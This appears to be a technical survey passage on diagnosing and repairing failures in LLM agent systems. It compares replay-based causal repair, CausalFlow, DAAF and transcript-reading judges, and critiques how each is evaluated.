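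More replays of this task would make the four success rates more precise but would not single out one cause. To choose a repair, the developer needs to know what each one costs and how it affects other tasks. Rewriting the description is probably cheaper, but the new model might also fix many unrelated failures. Deciding which component was responsible also requires a standard for what each should have done, such as a rule that tool descriptions must be unambiguous. CARE's earliest-defect rule is one such convention.

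### Separating a repair from a lucky rerun

The previous section used control forks to measure how often a run would succeed on a second attempt anyway. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test repairs without them. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes K replacements, normally three, and the step's responsibility score is

R(i) = max over k from 1 to K of [1 if the run succeeds with replacement k at step i, otherwise 0]

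One success in three attempts is therefore enough to call the step responsible. If a continuation succeeds by luck with probability q, a step unrelated to the failure still gets a score of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)³.

*Repair or Resample?* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) found that rerunning the agents without any guidance repaired 6.9% of the multi-agent failures in its dataset, which gives a rough value for q. At that rate, an irrelevant step would get a score of 1 about 19% of the time. In a run with ten irrelevant steps, the chance of blaming at least one of them would be 88% if the attempts were independent.

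CausalFlow reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks. In a further test with five attempts per step, 100 failed runs on school mathematics problems contained 615 steps with at least two successful repairs, or about six per run. Because so many steps can be repaired, a score of 1 is weak evidence that a step contains the original mistake.

Other features of the experiment weaken the evidence. The program executed the repaired runs only on the programming benchmark, and a language model predicted or graded the outcomes on the other three. The model that proposed repairs saw the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate per attempt by 21 points on one set of search questions, but made little difference in mathematics and helped slightly in programming. The reported precision of 68% to 84% is not an independent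 check, because the method blames a step when a repair there succeeds, and the precision measure counts the blame as correct for the same reason.

ReplayRCA subtracts the luck. Its measure, called causal repair, is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action replayed

Both rates come from five continuations of the same agent from the same step, and the runs with the original action are the control forks. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures from a simulated retailer's back office, chosen because the agents kept failing when restarted at their first irreversible action. Agents restarted at a random step with nothing changed still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Subtracting the control forks' success rate brought this to −0.6 points, close to the correct value of zero.

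Thirteen models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. Their average causal repair ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. At the highest setting, Haiku's score rose to 47.4.

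In one of these failures, an agent paid several refunds and then sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models proposed a better email. With seven of those emails, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, a causal repair of 80 points. Two other models proposed looking up an order nine steps earlier, which succeeded three times out of five, compared with none for the control. Another model changed the amount of a refund, which lowered the success rate from three in five to none. CausalFlow's score can't fall below zero, so it doesn't show when a change does harm.

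The email and the earlier lookup are again two repairs for one failure. But the evidence for the lookup is weak, because chance could easily produce a split of three successes to none (p = 0.17).

Fresh attempts can also work nearly as well as repairs based on diagnosis, or better. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) compared repairing a program, using its execution record, to writing a new one on the same budget. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, repair fixed 26.7% of the remaining failures and fresh attempts fixed 22.4%. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, fresh attempts fixed 6.5% and repair fixed 4.9%. Reporting the 26.7% repair rate without this comparison would greatly overstate the value of the diagnosis.

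### Learning which part to replace

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, use replays to train a small model that recommends which part of an agent to replace. They tested it on telecom customer-service tasks from the successor to tau-bench. The method starts with a registry of editable parts, each with an identifier, a version, a location, its dependencies and an approved replacement. The experiment used five:

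- the instruction in the prompt
- the system template in the prompt
- the company policy
- the technical-support procedure
- the setting for parallel tool calls

DAAF chooses among replacements written in advance and doesn't write new ones. For example, it can choose to replace a support procedure written as a manual with one written as a workflow, or to turn off parallel tool calls. The model weights are not in the registry, so DAAF can never recommend a new model.

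To generate the training data, Yuan and colleagues put the five replacements in a random order and added them one at a time, running the whole task before the first replacement and after each one. With two orders and two repeats, each task took 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 runs, or 5,280 runs for 220 tasks. The average change when a part is replaced estimates its Shapley value. They then trained a model with only 6,757 parameters to predict these values from the request, the record of the run, and the old and new versions of each part. The model can make a recommendation for a new failure without replaying it.

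The original agent failed 83 of 114 new tasks. The table compares DAAF with GPT-5.6 Luna on those failures. GPT-5.6 Luna read the run's record and descriptions of the five parts. A choice is valid if separate test runs had shown that replacing the chosen part repairs the failure.

| Method | Valid first choice | Failures recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAAF | 80.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.0% | 35.7% |
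| Random choice | 37.3% | not reported |
| Rerun without changes | | 12.0% |

The 37.3% for random choice means that, on average, almost two of the five replacements could each repair a given failure. Failures in this experiment therefore commonly had more than one sufficient repair.

DAAF may have learned little more than that one replacement, the new support procedure, is usually best. In the training runs, applying that procedure alone changed the outcome 52% of the time, compared with at most 1.3% for each of the other four replacements. DAAF also seems to have flagged every new run as a failure. Its combined score for detection and repair is 2C/(P + F), where C is the number of correctly repaired failures, P the number of runs it flagged and F the number of failures. The reported 68.02% requires C = 67 and P = 114, and there were only 114 runs, 31 of which were successes.

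A follow-up experiment on adding a second replacement starts with the support procedure already replaced, which also suggests that DAAF usually selected that procedure. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a simple rule that always replaces the procedure, so the results are good evidence for the new procedure but weak evidence that DAAF can diagnose individual failures.

The follow-up shows that testing parts separately can miss a useful repair. Adding the new prompt instruction after DAAF's first repair raised recovery from 62.7% to 81.5%, a gain of 18.8 points (95% interval 10.8 to 26.9). In the training runs, replacing the instruction alone had changed only 0.5% of outcomes.

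### Judges that only read transcripts

Reading a transcript is much cheaper than replaying a run. A common test of this approach is Who&When, a set of recorded multi-agent failures in which people labelled the decisive step. According to Bonagiri and colleagues, the best models in the original test identified that step only 14.2% of the time. Yuan and colleagues report higher figures for newer methods, though they caution that the comparison isn't strictly matched by model:

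| Method | 126 runs of algorithm-generated systems | 58 runs of hand-built systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the whole transcript at once | 22.2% | 1.7% |
| Read it step by step | 30.2% | 24.1% |
| AgentDebugX, a debugging toolkit | 42.1% | 19.0% |
| DAAF's transcript reader | 48.0% | 25.9% |

How often a model picks the labeled step is a poor measure of whether changing that step repairs the failure. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of earlier benchmarks in which always naming the last step counted as correct 67% to 96% of the time. In their own test, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step lowered its causal repair score from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Of all the models tested, GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as most of the others, but it ranked eighth by causal repair.

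Transcripts can still be useful when accuracy on labels is low. The 13 models in ReplayRCA also worked only from the recorded run and the task materials, and their corrections raised success by 32 to 51 points. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for multi-agent systems, treats a diagnosis from a log as an untested hypothesis until someone executes it. Combining the two methods is sensible because a transcript reader can propose a few repairs with little effort and replay can test them. There is less evidence that transcript readers can choose the right component. In the DAAF experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna was right about three more of the 83 failures than random choice.

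### Irreversible actions and the cost of replay

An evaluator can't repeatedly refund a real customer to compare versions of an agent. Liu and Li list such irreversible operations as a limit on replay, along with the hidden state and changing services discussed earlier. ReplayRCA and DAAF avoid the problem by using simulated environments. CARE checks that a corrected decision is acceptable given the information the model had at the time, but passing this check doesn't mean the tool call would succeed or the conversation would end well.

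When replaying a production failure, the evaluator can replace the real tool with a simulated one, or stop each replay just before the irreversible action and compare what the agent was about to do. A simulated tool has to reproduce the real tool's faults. If the real order lookup returned an old order and the simulated one returns the right order, the failure may disappear whichever component the evaluator changes. Control runs with nothing changed would reveal this, because the failure would disappear there too.

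Replaying every combination takes many runs. Switching the model, instructions and tools independently between two versions gives eight configurations. Distinguishing a 50% recovery rate from a 12% recovery rate on plain reruns takes about 20 runs per configuration, or 160 runs for a single failure. CausalFlow's main experiments cost about $85 in model fees, or 15 cents per reported repair, but most of those repairs were never executed. DAAF spreads its runs over many tasks and tests only some of the combinations. It uses 24 runs per task, while running all 32 combinations twice would take 64.

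### What failures alone can't show

Looking only at failed tasks makes a rerun of the same agent look like an improvement. When Yuan and colleagues reran the unchanged agent, it recovered 12% of the 83 failures, or about ten tasks. But its success rate over all 114 tasks was 28.7%, close to the original 27.2%. About eight of the 31 original successes must therefore have failed on the rerun.

Some repairs break tasks that used to work, so an evaluator needs to test repairs on successful runs too, and check whether more of them fail than when rerun unchanged. Successful runs also help identify which agents may have caused the failures. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes *FAMAS* as ranking agents by how differently they occur in failed and successful runs. A search agent that appears in 90% of failed runs is not especially suspicious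 if it also appears in 90% of successful runs.

Canale and Soulis started with 124 clean failures, of which 78 recurred in at least one of two new attempts and 62 passed the later stability check. This selection makes their measurements more precise but limits the results to failures that an agent repeats. An occasional failure needs many more replays, because the unchanged agent already succeeds most of the time.
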